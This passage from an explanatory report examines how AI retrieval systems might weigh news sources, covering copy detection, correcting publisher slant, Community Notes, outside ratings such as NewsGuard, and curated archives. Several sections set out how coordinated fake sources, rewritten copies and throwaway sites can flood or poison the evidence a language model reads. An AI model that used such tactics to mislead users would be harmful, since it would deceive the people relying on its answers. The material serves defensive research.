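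Now suppose one source copies 80% of its answers from the other. They share a false answer if the original is wrong and the copier copies it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, plus a tiny chance that they make the same mistake separately. Dividing the probability under copying by the probability under independence shows how much each observation changes the odds:

| What the two sources do | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Odds of copying multiplied by |
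|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Give different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

Agreement between two sources is strong evidence of copying if both are wrong, but very weak evidence if both are right. Dong and colleagues then count only the part of each vote that is likely to be independent. If copying is certain and the copying rate is 80%, the original source gets a full vote, the first copier gets 0.2 of a vote, and a second copier of the same material gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of a vote.

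They tested this on an earlier version of the bookstore listings. A plain vote found the right authors for 71% of books. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, detecting copies raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Treating similar author lists as partial support for each other brought it to 89%. A vote among the ten most-copied stores was right for only 58% of the books, so the stores that others copied often were not especially accurate.

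These stores were careless rather than strategic. None of the four methods that Maguluri and colleagues attacked looks for copying, so nobody has shown how well copy detection would work against their fake sources.

Copy detection needs to know which answers are false. Berti-Equille and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the system also needs to know who copies in order to find the truth. In the five-source example, two coordinated sources share four false answers and six true ones. With the probabilities above, that multiplies the odds of copying by nearly 8 million, while the ten true answers that the honest sources share multiply theirs by about 6. But if the system relies on the first vote, which the coalition won, to decide what is true, the two numbers are swapped, because the honest sources now appear to share four false answers. The system then discounts their votes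 as copies.

Dong and colleagues warn that a source with many duplicates can dominate the first round, after which its copies seem to share only true answers. Their method therefore looks for copying from the start, when it treats no answer as settled. In the example, the two groups look the same before any vote, because the members of each group agree with each other on all ten questions. If the system treats both groups as copies, the coalition's votes count as 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 and the honest sources' votes as 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. This nearly eliminates the coalition's lead, but the coalition still wins.

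Shared mistakes also can't reveal every kind of dependence. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2014) points out that methods based on common mistakes are ineffective when sources are correlated on true information. This is a serious gap for slanted text, because outlets that publish only accurate stories but leave out the same inconvenient ones share no false answers.

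The opposite error is also possible. Berti-Equille and colleagues note that two sources may agree on a narrow set of political questions because they share the same beliefs, without copying. This distinction matters less than it seems when weighting sources, because the effective number of sources depends on whether their errors are correlated, whatever the cause.

### Evidence of copying that doesn't require the truth

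Word-for-word matches between sources suggest copying, whether or not the text is true. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy in another outlet. They labelled 150 of the matching pairs and attributed 52 to news agency stories, 40 to outlets with the same owner, 22 to syndication and 8 to press releases. Most of the rest were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages.

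Their text matcher linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had rewritten. Rewriting takes little effort, so matching words won't stop a publisher from posing as several.

Metales and colleagues had more success comparing names, dates and numbers. A reporter who covers an event independently usually finds a new witness or figure, while a rewrite tends to keep the old ones. Their test flags a later article as a copy when fewer than 40% of these details are new. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them, and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. When they told the rewriting model to invent extra details, the test caught 74%. It recognised only 17% of articles that journalists based on the same agency story or press release, because the journalists usually added material of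 their own.

Even a good detector can fail against a large network. If it has a 92% chance of catching each of ten copies and the misses are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one copy gets through and looks like a second source. In practice the misses may be concentrated in a few networks. When Metales and colleagues generated 20 networks of ten rewrites each, the test caught every rewrite in 17 of them.

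They also measured how much removing copies helps. They inserted false claims into real news articles and asked phi4, a small language model, whether to accept each claim. The model received either all the reports of a claim or only one report from each group of detected copies.

| How the false claim spread | Accepted with all reports | Accepted with copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| One report and ten reprints | 57% | 9% |
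| One report and ten rewrites | 67% | 14% |
| One report and ten rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two coordinated reports, neither copied from the other | 62% | 61% |

Removing copies lowered phi4's acceptance rate for true claims by only 2.4 points. The result for reprints is somewhat inflated because the researchers had used the same text matcher to find those articles. The results for rewrites don't have this problem.

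Telling the model about the copies worked less well than removing them. A note that three reports were reprints of a single wire story made no significant difference to phi4. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, rejected every claim, including true ones, even though it had accepted most claims that came with a single report and no note.

Timing can help reveal copying when wording doesn't. Berti-Equille and colleagues suggest looking for sources that make the same updates within a short time of each other, especially if few other sources make them. If one of two sources often publishes first, it is also less likely to be the copier. Tang and colleagues traced the Chinese promotional network using timing, shared titles and shared clients. Shared clients are useful evidence because a network can change its wording and schedule more easily than it can stop promoting the companies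 that pay it.

Ownership can connect outlets that share no text. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that public ownership records, or the chain of redirects behind a link, can reveal a publisher's stake in a subject when the retrieved passage doesn't. A RAG system that passes only the passage to the model discards this information.

Citations can show that apparently separate reports have one origin. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, includes cases where two chains of pages look independent but both lead back to the same weak source. A system that only counted websites would miss the shared source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a language model to trace each source to its "evidence root", the original interview, experiment or dataset behind its support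 for a claim. Two articles about the same press release then count as one piece of evidence, and a page that only summarises other outlets adds none.

None of this works reliably against sources that agree on a false story and then write it up separately, with different details and no citations. Removing copies barely changed how often phi4 accepted such claims, and Metales and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved. Maguluri and colleagues avoided the problem by using information from before the attack. Their system ranked established bookstores above newcomers, based on how many books each store had listed and how consistently the store formatted authors' names. It chose the right authors for 63% of the books no matter how many fake stores the researchers added. They acknowledge that an attacker could defeat the system by first publishing enough ordinary listings to count as established.

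## Can house-effect correction be applied to documents?

A poll averager can subtract a pollster's lean because every poll gives a number for the same quantity. Most documents contain no such number, so a system that corrected publishers this way would have to create one. It would also need a counterpart for each part of the polling model.

| In the polling model | Closest counterpart in text | Where the two differ |
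|---|---|---|
| Poll result | A score for how far a document supports a claim | Someone has to produce the score, and makes errors |
| True opinion that day | How far the evidence supports the claim | New evidence can change it overnight |
| House effect | The publisher's slant on the subject | A publisher can slant one article and not the next |
| Sampling error | Chance differences between articles, plus scoring errors | No sample size gives its typical size |
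| Election result | A later official count, measurement or ruling | For most contested claims, none ever arrives |

### Turning text into a number

A stance score might run from −1 for a document that fully rejects a claim to +1 for one that fully endorses it. The easiest way to get one is to ask a language model. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of what people write to AI systems, used models to label whether each message was political, whether its writer took a position, and where that position lay. It gave messages without a position no score, rather than a zero. Documents need the same treatment, because a page that never mentions a claim is different from one that weighs it and takes a middle position.

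The models agreed with human coders on whether a message was political in 84.9% of 3,000 cases, but that is easier to judge than ideological position. To validate the ideological positions, the study compared two models with each other, which can't reveal a lean that both share.

Language models are much better at recognising contradictions than smaller differences. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026) used a language model to compare the answers that 102 patient handbooks from 23 US transplant centres give to the same questions. Two human annotators checked 200 pairs of answers and agreed on 146. On those 146, the model scored 0.99 out of 1 at identifying direct contradictions, but only 0.69 at identifying answers that differed in substance without contradicting each other. Slanted articles usually differ from fair ones in substance without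 contradicting them.

Telling the model more about the author can help. *Read Between the Lines* (2025), which tests models on political bias in Bangla news, cites an experiment in which such context improved accuracy by 17.5% to 38.5%. This is risky for house effects, because a model that knows the publisher may base its score partly on the publisher's reputation. The correction would then subtract the same lean a second time. In one method from *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025), the model is given only a web address, such as foxnews.com, and asked whether the site is pro-Trump or pro-Russian. Its answer summarizes the outlet's reputation without measuring any article, so the method would be useless for a brand-new site.

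Researchers measured media slant before language models could analyze articles. *A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) compared how often news outlets and members of Congress cited various think tanks and policy groups. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, scores each member from 0 to 100 on how liberally they vote. Members who cited the American Conservative Union had an average score of 16, and those who cited the National Organization for Women averaged 79 (*New study detects media's liberal tilt*). An outlet that cites groups in the same proportions as a certain senator gets a score like that senator's, so nobody has to judge whether a think tank is liberal or an article is fair.

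The method put 18 of 20 national outlets to the left of the centrist voter, but the result is fragile. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan objected that journalists and politicians may cite the same group for different reasons. According to VoxEU, John Gasper found that the liberal bias essentially disappears if one group, the National Taxpayers Union, is left out. A publisher that knew about the method could also change its score by citing different groups, without changing its slant.

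### A zero point that moves

Groseclose and Milyo's scale also needed a zero point. They used the average ADA score of Congress, so, as Nyhan points out, any deviation from that average counted as bias. With a different Congress, the same articles could have received different bias scores. Jackman could replace an arbitrary zero point with an election result, but there is no equivalent result for who started a border clash or whether a food additive is safe.

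Without an anchor, the obvious choice is to assume that publishers are right on average. Flooding defeats this. Suppose ten honest publishers each put a figure at 50, and a strategic source runs sites that put it at 60:

| Slanted sites | Corrected figure | Apparent lean of each honest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9 | −0.9 |
| 10 | 55.0 | −5.0 |
| 30 | 57.5 | −7.5 |

With 30 slanted sites, the correction raises every figure from an honest source by 7.5 points to remove a lean that doesn't exist. Pollster C in the three-pollster example couldn't cause this error, because all its polls carried one name. House-effect correction protects an average against a source that publishes too much under its own name, but not against one that uses many names.

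### When subtraction makes a report less accurate

A pollster's lean comes mostly from methods it applies to every poll, but a publisher can choose what to slant. Suppose a news agency has published 20 articles, each with one figure. The figures in the two articles about a border dispute are 10 points too favourable to its government, and the other 18 are accurate. The agency's average lean is therefore 1 point. Subtracting 1 point from every figure leaves the two slanted ones 9 points too favourable and makes the 18 accurate ones 1 point too unfavourable.

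Estimating a separate lean for each subject would help, but it leaves fewer articles for each estimate, and partial pooling removes less of the lean when there are fewer articles. If the noise in a single article is twice the typical spread of house effects, partial pooling removes 83% of a measured lean with 20 articles, but only 33% with two.

Even within a subject, some of the news that favours a publisher is true. If an agency exaggerates half its economic figures by 10 points and reports the other half accurately, its average lean is 5 points. Subtracting that average from every figure leaves them all off by 5 points, including those that were accurate.

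Yes/no claims require a different calculation, because they contain no number from which to subtract the publisher's bias. The correction depends instead on how much more likely the publisher is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a ministry calls a factory safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 60% of the time when it isn't, and otherwise calls it unsafe. An announcement that the factory is safe multiplies the odds that it is safe by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. An admission that it is unsafe divides those odds by 0.40/0.05, or 8. A system that simply gave the ministry a low weight would make too little use of the admission, which is more informative than the announcement. The two percentages can only be estimated from past cases in which the truth came out.

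Omission is even harder to correct, since a missing report has no score to adjust. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) labels individual facts in news articles as biased when their selection favours one side, and stresses that such a fact may well be true. Subtracting a lean from a true fact would make it inaccurate and would not recover the facts the outlet left out. A missing answer isn't good evidence of slant either. In a second paper on the transplant handbooks, *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education* (2026), Li, Padman and Krishnan paired the handbooks' answers to each question. In 91.1% of nearly 1.8 million pairs, at least one handbook had no answer, sometimes because the question was outside its scope.

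### Throwaway sites

Partial pooling corrects a source only slightly when it has just one or two articles from it, and a strategic source can exploit this by never using a site for long. Suppose the typical spread of house effects is 5 points, the noise in one article is 10 points, and a publisher has 100 articles that are all slanted by 10 points. Assume also, in the method's favor, that the system has the correct zero point for slant.

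| How the publisher spreads 100 articles | Share of the slant removed | Slant left in each article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 site with 100 articles | 96% | 0.4 points |
| 10 sites with 10 articles each | 71% | 2.9 points |
| 100 sites with 1 article each | 20% | 8.0 points |

The last row follows from the partial pooling formula. When a site has one article and the noise is twice the spread, the correction removes 1/(1 + 2²), or a fifth, of the site's slant. Splitting the articles across 100 sites leaves about 20 times as much slant as publishing them all on one.

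A system could shrink each new site's estimated lean toward the average for new sites instead of toward zero, as Silver Bulletin does with polls that have partisan sponsors. With one article from each of 100 new sites, the system could learn a lot about new sites in general, even though it would know little about any one of them.

How well this works depends on who else is in the group. The table continues the example, assuming that new sites are either honest or slanted by 10 points:

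| Assumption about new sites | Error left in a slanted article | Error added to an honest article |
|---|---|---|
| No lean on average | +8.0 | 0 |
| Half are slanted | +4.0 | −4.0 |
| Nine in ten are slanted | +0.9 | −8.3 |

The group-based correction gets the average right by skewing honest newcomers in the direction opposite to the group's slant. A new local newspaper would be corrected for the slant of propaganda sites that launched in the same month. When a group contains both kinds of site, giving all its members less weight is safer than shifting what they report.

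The type also has to indicate the direction of the bias, as "paid for by the Republican candidate", "owned by this government" and "written by the manufacturer" do. "Registered last month" doesn't, unless the system can find out whom the site serves, and a publisher that uses throwaway sites will try to hide that.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is the closest thing to house-effect correction for text in large-scale use. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Originally, a vote decided which notes everyone else saw. In March 2022, X began requiring support from people with different points of view. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026)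 found that moderation became less polarised after this change.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title, describe the method. It models each rating as a sum of four terms:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generous rater u is, and i_n is how helpful note n is. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint f_u matches the note's viewpoint f_n. It is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The system estimates all of these from the ratings alone. It then selects notes by i_n, the part of the ratings that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains.

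Suppose the general level is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Nine raters on one side mark a note as helpful and one on the other side marks it as unhelpful, for a raw average of 0.9. The ratings fit exactly if the note has a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.1, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. The original threshold for display was 0.4, so this note stays hidden. If all ten had marked it as helpful, its helpfulness would have been 0.6 and it would have appeared. (The real system also shrinks its estimates. It penalises the helpfulness and generosity terms five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms, so it attributes as much as it can to viewpoint.)

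The generosity term works like a pollster's house effect. The viewpoint term also allows for a rater who is biased upward on one note and downward on another, which a single effect per source can't represent.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method in surveys. People who saw a note it had chosen were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a supermajority vote. They had used that survey to pick the best of several algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. A later survey of new notes, including some just below the threshold for display, found a reduction of 26%. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system, cite an outside study that found 97% of a set of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines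 entirely accurate. A single AI writer now produces 52% of the notes that X displays, but human raters still decide which notes appear.

Requiring agreement across viewpoints leaves most notes unpublished. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that only 10% of 437,396 notes were ever displayed. Of those, 30.2% later disappeared, partly because displaying them drew hostile ratings from people who usually disagreed with the note's writer. The method also publishes the smallest share of notes on the subjects where slant is most common. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza.

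One viewpoint per rater may also be too few. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second axis of disagreement, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding it reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, and adding a third reduced it almost no further. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also didn't divide raters on the second axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most on it. Some of the unpublished notes may be less helpful, and a model with two axes wouldn't publish them under the current rule either. But it would show that one group strongly supported them, whereas the present model records them as mildly unpopular.

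New raters on Community Notes cause the same problem as throwaway websites. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the model shrinks a new rater's estimated viewpoint toward zero, so a partisan with a fresh account looks neutral. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that a small minority of raters can keep good notes from appearing by deliberately marking them down.

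Researchers disagree about how to decide which raters deserve more influence. Since September 2022, X has tied contributors' privileges to how often their ratings match the final outcome. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that raters in the minority then moved toward the majority. The researchers would instead give more weight to raters whose ratings stay close to what the model predicts for them, even if those raters often disagree with the consensus. Goyal and colleagues object to rewarding consistency, because a rater who always votes the party line is also consistent. They give more weight to raters whose scores, once viewpoint is removed, track the estimated quality of notes. Their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current method's accuracy on heavily rated notes. Accuracy here means closeness to the estimate from all the ratings,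 since nobody has a list of which notes are truly good. None of these methods will detect a mistake that both political camps share.

A system could try the same model on documents by treating publishers as raters and claims as notes. A claim would then score well if publishers that usually oppose each other, such as rival state media, both supported it. However, most publishers never write about most claims, whereas half of the notes in Andreou and Sirivianos's data have at least 37 ratings. The system would therefore have too few shared claims to learn which publishers usually disagree, except among large outlets that cover the same news every day.

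### Differences that aren't slant

Sources can differ consistently without any of them having an interest in misleading readers. One transplant centre's handbook allows exercise 6 weeks after the operation, while another recommends waiting 8 to 12 weeks. When two handbooks answered the same question, Li, Padman and Krishnan's model classified their answers as different in substance 19.8% of the time and as contradictory only 0.06% of the time. The 19.8% figure is rough, given the model's performance on such differences in the human check.

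There is weak evidence that each hospital has something like a house effect. Handbooks from the same centre about different organs agreed 86.1% of the time, slightly more than handbooks from different centres about the same organ, which agreed 83.7% of the time. The gap almost disappeared among handbooks short enough for the model to read in full.

Correcting these differences would be a mistake even if they were perfectly consistent. A patient needs the advice of the centre that did the operation, which reflects its own protocols and patients. Averaging 6 and 12 weeks gives 9 weeks, which possibly no surgeon recommends. A system that measures only how far sources deviate from each other can't distinguish a cautious hospital from a dishonest one. It should report the differing advice, with the source of each recommendation and the patients it is meant for.

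### Where correction should work

House-effect correction works best on forecasts. If a finance ministry predicts economic growth every year, a system can measure its lean by comparing the predictions with the actual figures, without consulting any other publisher. Because the actual figures are the baseline, nobody can shift it by flooding the system with documents. If the ministry's forecasts have been a percentage point too high on average for ten years, the system has good reason to subtract most of a point from the next one, unless the ministry has changed how it makes them.

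House-effect correction can also be applied to figures that the same publisher reports repeatedly, such as harvests, casualties or crowd sizes, if an independent count exists for at least some of them. Without one, a biased series can still show the direction of change if the bias stays constant, but a ministry under pressure to show progress may exaggerate more each year.

Many review sites rate the same phones and mattresses out of ten, and this common scale and overlap make it easy to subtract each site's generosity. A term like the viewpoint term in Community Notes could detect a site's preference for one brand. Laboratory tests can set the zero point for measuring bias in ratings of qualities such as battery life, but not comfort or taste. The method would do little against the Chinese promotional network of thousands of accounts that Tang and colleagues traced, unless the system first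 identified which accounts belonged together.

Correction is unsuitable for one-off allegations, disputes over law or history, and subjects where publishers slant their coverage by leaving things out. A system can still give some publishers less weight on those questions, but it has to base the weights on something other than how far each publisher has deviated from the rest.

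## Should a system use outside ratings of publishers?

A system can also use ratings that people have already given publishers. This avoids the main weakness of comparing sources with each other, because a hundred coordinated websites can't raise their ratings just by agreeing. But it makes the system dependent on the raters, and the best-known one in the United States, NewsGuard, has been in a dispute with the federal government since 2025.

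### Where ratings come from

NewsGuard employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes nine weighted criteria of credibility and transparency. Analysts judge a site on each criterion and explain the result in a "Nutrition Label". According to the Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, the most important criterion is worth 22 points, with no partial credit. A site fails this criterion if it publishes so much false or seriously misleading content that visitors risk being misled on important topics.

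State Media Monitor, a database from the think tank Media and Journalism Research Center, has a narrower scope. It classifies state and public media by who funds them, who owns or runs them, and who controls what they publish. NPR used it, along with several lists of Russia-affiliated sites, to count state-controlled sources in chatbots' answers.

Organisations can also draw up a list of approved domains or give each type of source a fixed score, both of which take little work. A public information service in Iceland took its list of trusted domains from a fact-checking project that one doctoral student had built.

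### Filters, labels and multipliers

The simplest way to use a rating is as a filter that drops every page from publishers below some score. A small change in a rating near the cut-off can then remove or restore all of a publisher's pages. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, which examines NewsGuard's ratings from 2019 to 2024, found them reasonably stable since 2022. But researchers often treat 60 as the line between trustworthy and untrustworthy, and a few large outlets close to that line, such as Breitbart and Germany's *Bild*, cross it when NewsGuard re-rates them.

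A system can instead show the model the rating as a label beside the page. How much this helps depends on the model, because some models barely use a source's track record even when they can identify which source has the better record.

A multiplier changes the ranking before the model reads anything. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests the formula

score = similarity × source prior

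where the source prior is a number for how reliable that type of source usually is. The researchers chose the priors by hand for health information:

| Type of source | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

With these values, an AI-generated page ranks above a peer-reviewed one only if it is more than three times as similar to the question. The system took the 15 pages most similar to a question, multiplied each similarity by the prior, and kept the top five. In a test with 120 documents and ten questions, the share of relevant pages among those five rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

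Reranking had a much smaller effect on hostile pages. The collection included ten pages with false medical claims, and their share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. On average, reranking added 1.2 relevant pages per question but removed only 0.2 hostile ones. One likely reason is that the system had to fill five places from 15 candidates, which may not have included enough well-sourced pages on some topics. The number of hostile pages rose on two questions, which can happen when a hostile user-generated page, with a prior of 0.40, overtakes a harmless AI-generated one.

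Even this modest protection depended on the hostile pages being correctly labeled as AI-generated or user-generated. An attacker who could pass them off as research would avoid the penalty. Priors based on source type also fail when every source of that type has an interest in the answer. A health ministry that is hiding an outbreak would still get a prior of 0.90, higher than that of the newspaper that reports it.

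### Curated sources against the open web

The strictest way to use ratings is to let a system read only sources that the system's owner has approved. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with open web search before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the EU. A University of Iceland service for questions about the EU answered 287 questions twice, once from its own archive of about 670 vetted articles and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged unsuitable sources.

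| | Vetted archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Sources relevant, among answers that addressed the question | 78% | 65% |
| Publishable with minor edits, among the same answers | 87% | 72% |

The 6% and 35% aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag archive articles only as out of date and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Most flags also came from a single reviewer. Still, 87 of the 110 flags on web pages were for untrustworthiness. The answers that used flagged pages read about as well as the others, so a reader couldn't have spotted the problem from the prose.

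The archive's coverage was low because nobody had updated it since 2013. When the archive had nothing on a question, the model usually reported this instead of guessing. With a current archive, the system could answer more questions, but someone would have to keep paying for the updates. Einarsson and colleagues suggest adding the vetted articles to the web search's sources, so that the system can use them where they exist and still answer other questions.

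Asking the model to prefer trusted sites was a poor substitute for restricting it to them. When the prompt included the list of trusted domains, 21% of citations went to sites on the list, compared with 12% without it. Small technical changes may affect which sites the model cites more than the list does. The service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in its 287 web answers. The test of the prompt used the same model and questions a few days apart but collected citations in a different format. In that test, RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it.

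### Good outlets with false stories

A rating describes a publisher, but a system has to decide whether to believe a particular claim. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), a NewsGuard audit, describes a false report from the Israel-Iran war that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. *The Telegraph*, which NewsGuard rated 75 out of 100, and Australia's News.com.au, which it rated 100, both published the story. Six of 11 chatbots then repeated it as fact.

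Ratings would have made this error worse. A multiplier would have ranked the two news reports higher, but not the airline's denial, which was on a company website that a rating of news outlets wouldn't cover. Both reports also relied on the same misread flight-tracking data, so they weren't independent confirmations, even if both outlets were highly rated.

One site can also contain very different kinds of material. The students flagged Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news portal, eight times. Every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece by a member of the public, not on the newsroom's work. A single score for Vísir would be wrong for either the newsroom's work or the opinion pieces.

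NewsGuard answers this objection with a second product, a database of false claims with web addresses and search terms that help a system recognise them. This can catch a false story in a good newspaper, but only after an analyst has checked it, and it doesn't help with stories that are slanted by what they leave out. More generally, a publisher's record is still useful evidence when the system knows nothing else about a claim. That supports giving ratings moderate weight but letting other evidence outweigh them, such as a denial from the airline that supposedly made the flight.

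### Missing and outdated ratings

NewsGuard (2025) says it has data on more than 35,000 sources and its analysts have rated the sources that account for 95% of online engagement with news in nine countries. That is good coverage of what people read, but assistants also retrieve pages that almost nobody reads, such as the Chinese promotional network's articles.

The system needs a default score for unrated publishers. With the priors in the reranking study, a new local newspaper of unknown type would get 0.35 and need more than twice the similarity score of an established one to outrank it. A higher default would be fairer to the newspaper but would help every throwaway propaganda site too. As a compromise, the system could leave unrated pages in the results but require a second, independent source before stating their claims as fact.

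Ratings also go out of date. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America, to its state-controlled category. Applying the new label to old articles would misdescribe those published when the agency's outlets were more independent. Relabelling can also noticeably change results, as it did in Li and colleagues' study of state media. A system should therefore store the dates each label applies to.

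### The dispute over NewsGuard

Conservative critics say that NewsGuard's ratings favour the left. Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, reported that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. Vazquez wrote for the Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as media bias. Moon (2026), in *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings*, also published by the group, extends the complaint to news apps and a second rating firm.

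NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that many conservative outlets score well, including Fox News, which scores 20 points higher than the left-leaning MSNBC. The average gap could come from biased raters or from real differences in how often the outlets publish false stories, so it doesn't settle the argument. A better test would have people with different politics judge the same articles without knowing who published them.

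The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet that NewsGuard also rates, points out that NewsGuard gives the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* a score of 44.5 and the American conservative outlet Newsmax a score of 20. *China Daily* passes the 22-point criterion and Newsmax fails it. Without those points, the scores would be 22.5 and 20. A system that multiplied each article's weight by its publisher's rating would give a *China Daily* article more than twice the weight of an equally relevant one from Newsmax, mostly because of one yes/no judgment.

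NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, told the Free Beacon that *China Daily* didn't publish egregiously false claims often enough to fail. He also conceded that some of its claims may be false but impossible to disprove, because China controls the evidence. NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it, which is a reasonable rule for a rater but favours governments that suppress evidence. Under this rule, a publisher can also get a middling score despite a severe slant on a few subjects. *China Daily* denies evidence of abuses against the Uyghurs, so a system answering a question about Xinjiang should give it much less weight than its score of 44.5 suggests.

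The legal fight is about advertising, NewsGuard's older market. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, demanded records of NewsGuard's methods, ratings and customers. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argues that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and ad agencies had illegally agreed to use common lists of unsuitable publishers. He writes that the demand to NewsGuard was one of 17 still outstanding, and that NewsGuard's speech can't have been the cause because the other recipients hadn't said the same things.

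NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, accusing the agency of retaliating against its journalism. It cites a 2024 post in which Ferguson accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative media. It also objects to a condition the FTC placed on the merger of the advertising companies Omnicom and IPG. According to Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, the merged company can't use exclusion lists to separate publishers by political viewpoint unless a client directs it to. FIRE, the free speech group that represents NewsGuard, says the FTC drafted and amended the condition to keep the merged company from using NewsGuard's ratings.

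In April 2026 the FTC announced similar orders against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and it later added Havas, the last of the six largest agencies. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC then dropped its demand for the records, saying the settlements had made them unnecessary. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* instead calls this a retreat, noting that a court had already found a retaliatory motive behind a similar demand to the advocacy group Media Matters. But a judge refused to block the FTC's restrictions while NewsGuard's own case continued, because the company hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard argued its appeal on October 6, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*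 reports that the judges again asked what harm the company had suffered.

These orders apply to advertising agencies, not AI companies, but they show a risk of relying on one rater, since a dispute in another market could threaten the rater's business. NewsGuard says the legal costs of answering the FTC's demand exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

### What poll averagers can check

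Poll averagers face similar accusations when they exclude a firm, as Strength In Numbers does with Rasmussen Reports. But people can regularly check the averagers' judgment against election results. For example, Morris had singled out InsiderAdvantage and seven other firms for partisan ties, but in Stevenson's ranking after the November 2026 midterms, InsiderAdvantage had a smaller average error than Emerson. Critics of a news rating can point to individual mistakes, but no comparable result shows whether 44.5 was the right score.

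Averagers can also calculate how much excluding some pollsters changes the average. In 2024, Silver Bulletin reported that using only top-rated pollsters would have barely changed its average. An AI system could similarly answer a question with and without its source filter. If the answers match, the dispute over the ratings doesn't matter for that question. If they differ, the system can tell the user which publishers caused the difference. This would roughly double the computation needed for an answer, so it makes most sense for contested subjects.

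Facts about who owns and controls a publisher are easier to defend than overall scores, because critics can check them against public records. They also let the model limit its caution to particular subjects. If the Chinese government owns a newspaper, the model has reason to be cautious about its coverage of Xinjiang but not its football results, whereas a score of 44.5 applies equally to both.

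### What AI companies say they do

AI companies describe how they treat sources in general terms. OpenAI referred NPR to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and says they should use "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Anthropic said that Claude should note when claims are disputed or when a source may have a particular viewpoint. Microsoft said that its AI answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Meta pointed to data filtering and safety training. None of the four companies explained in these statements how it decides which sources are reliable.

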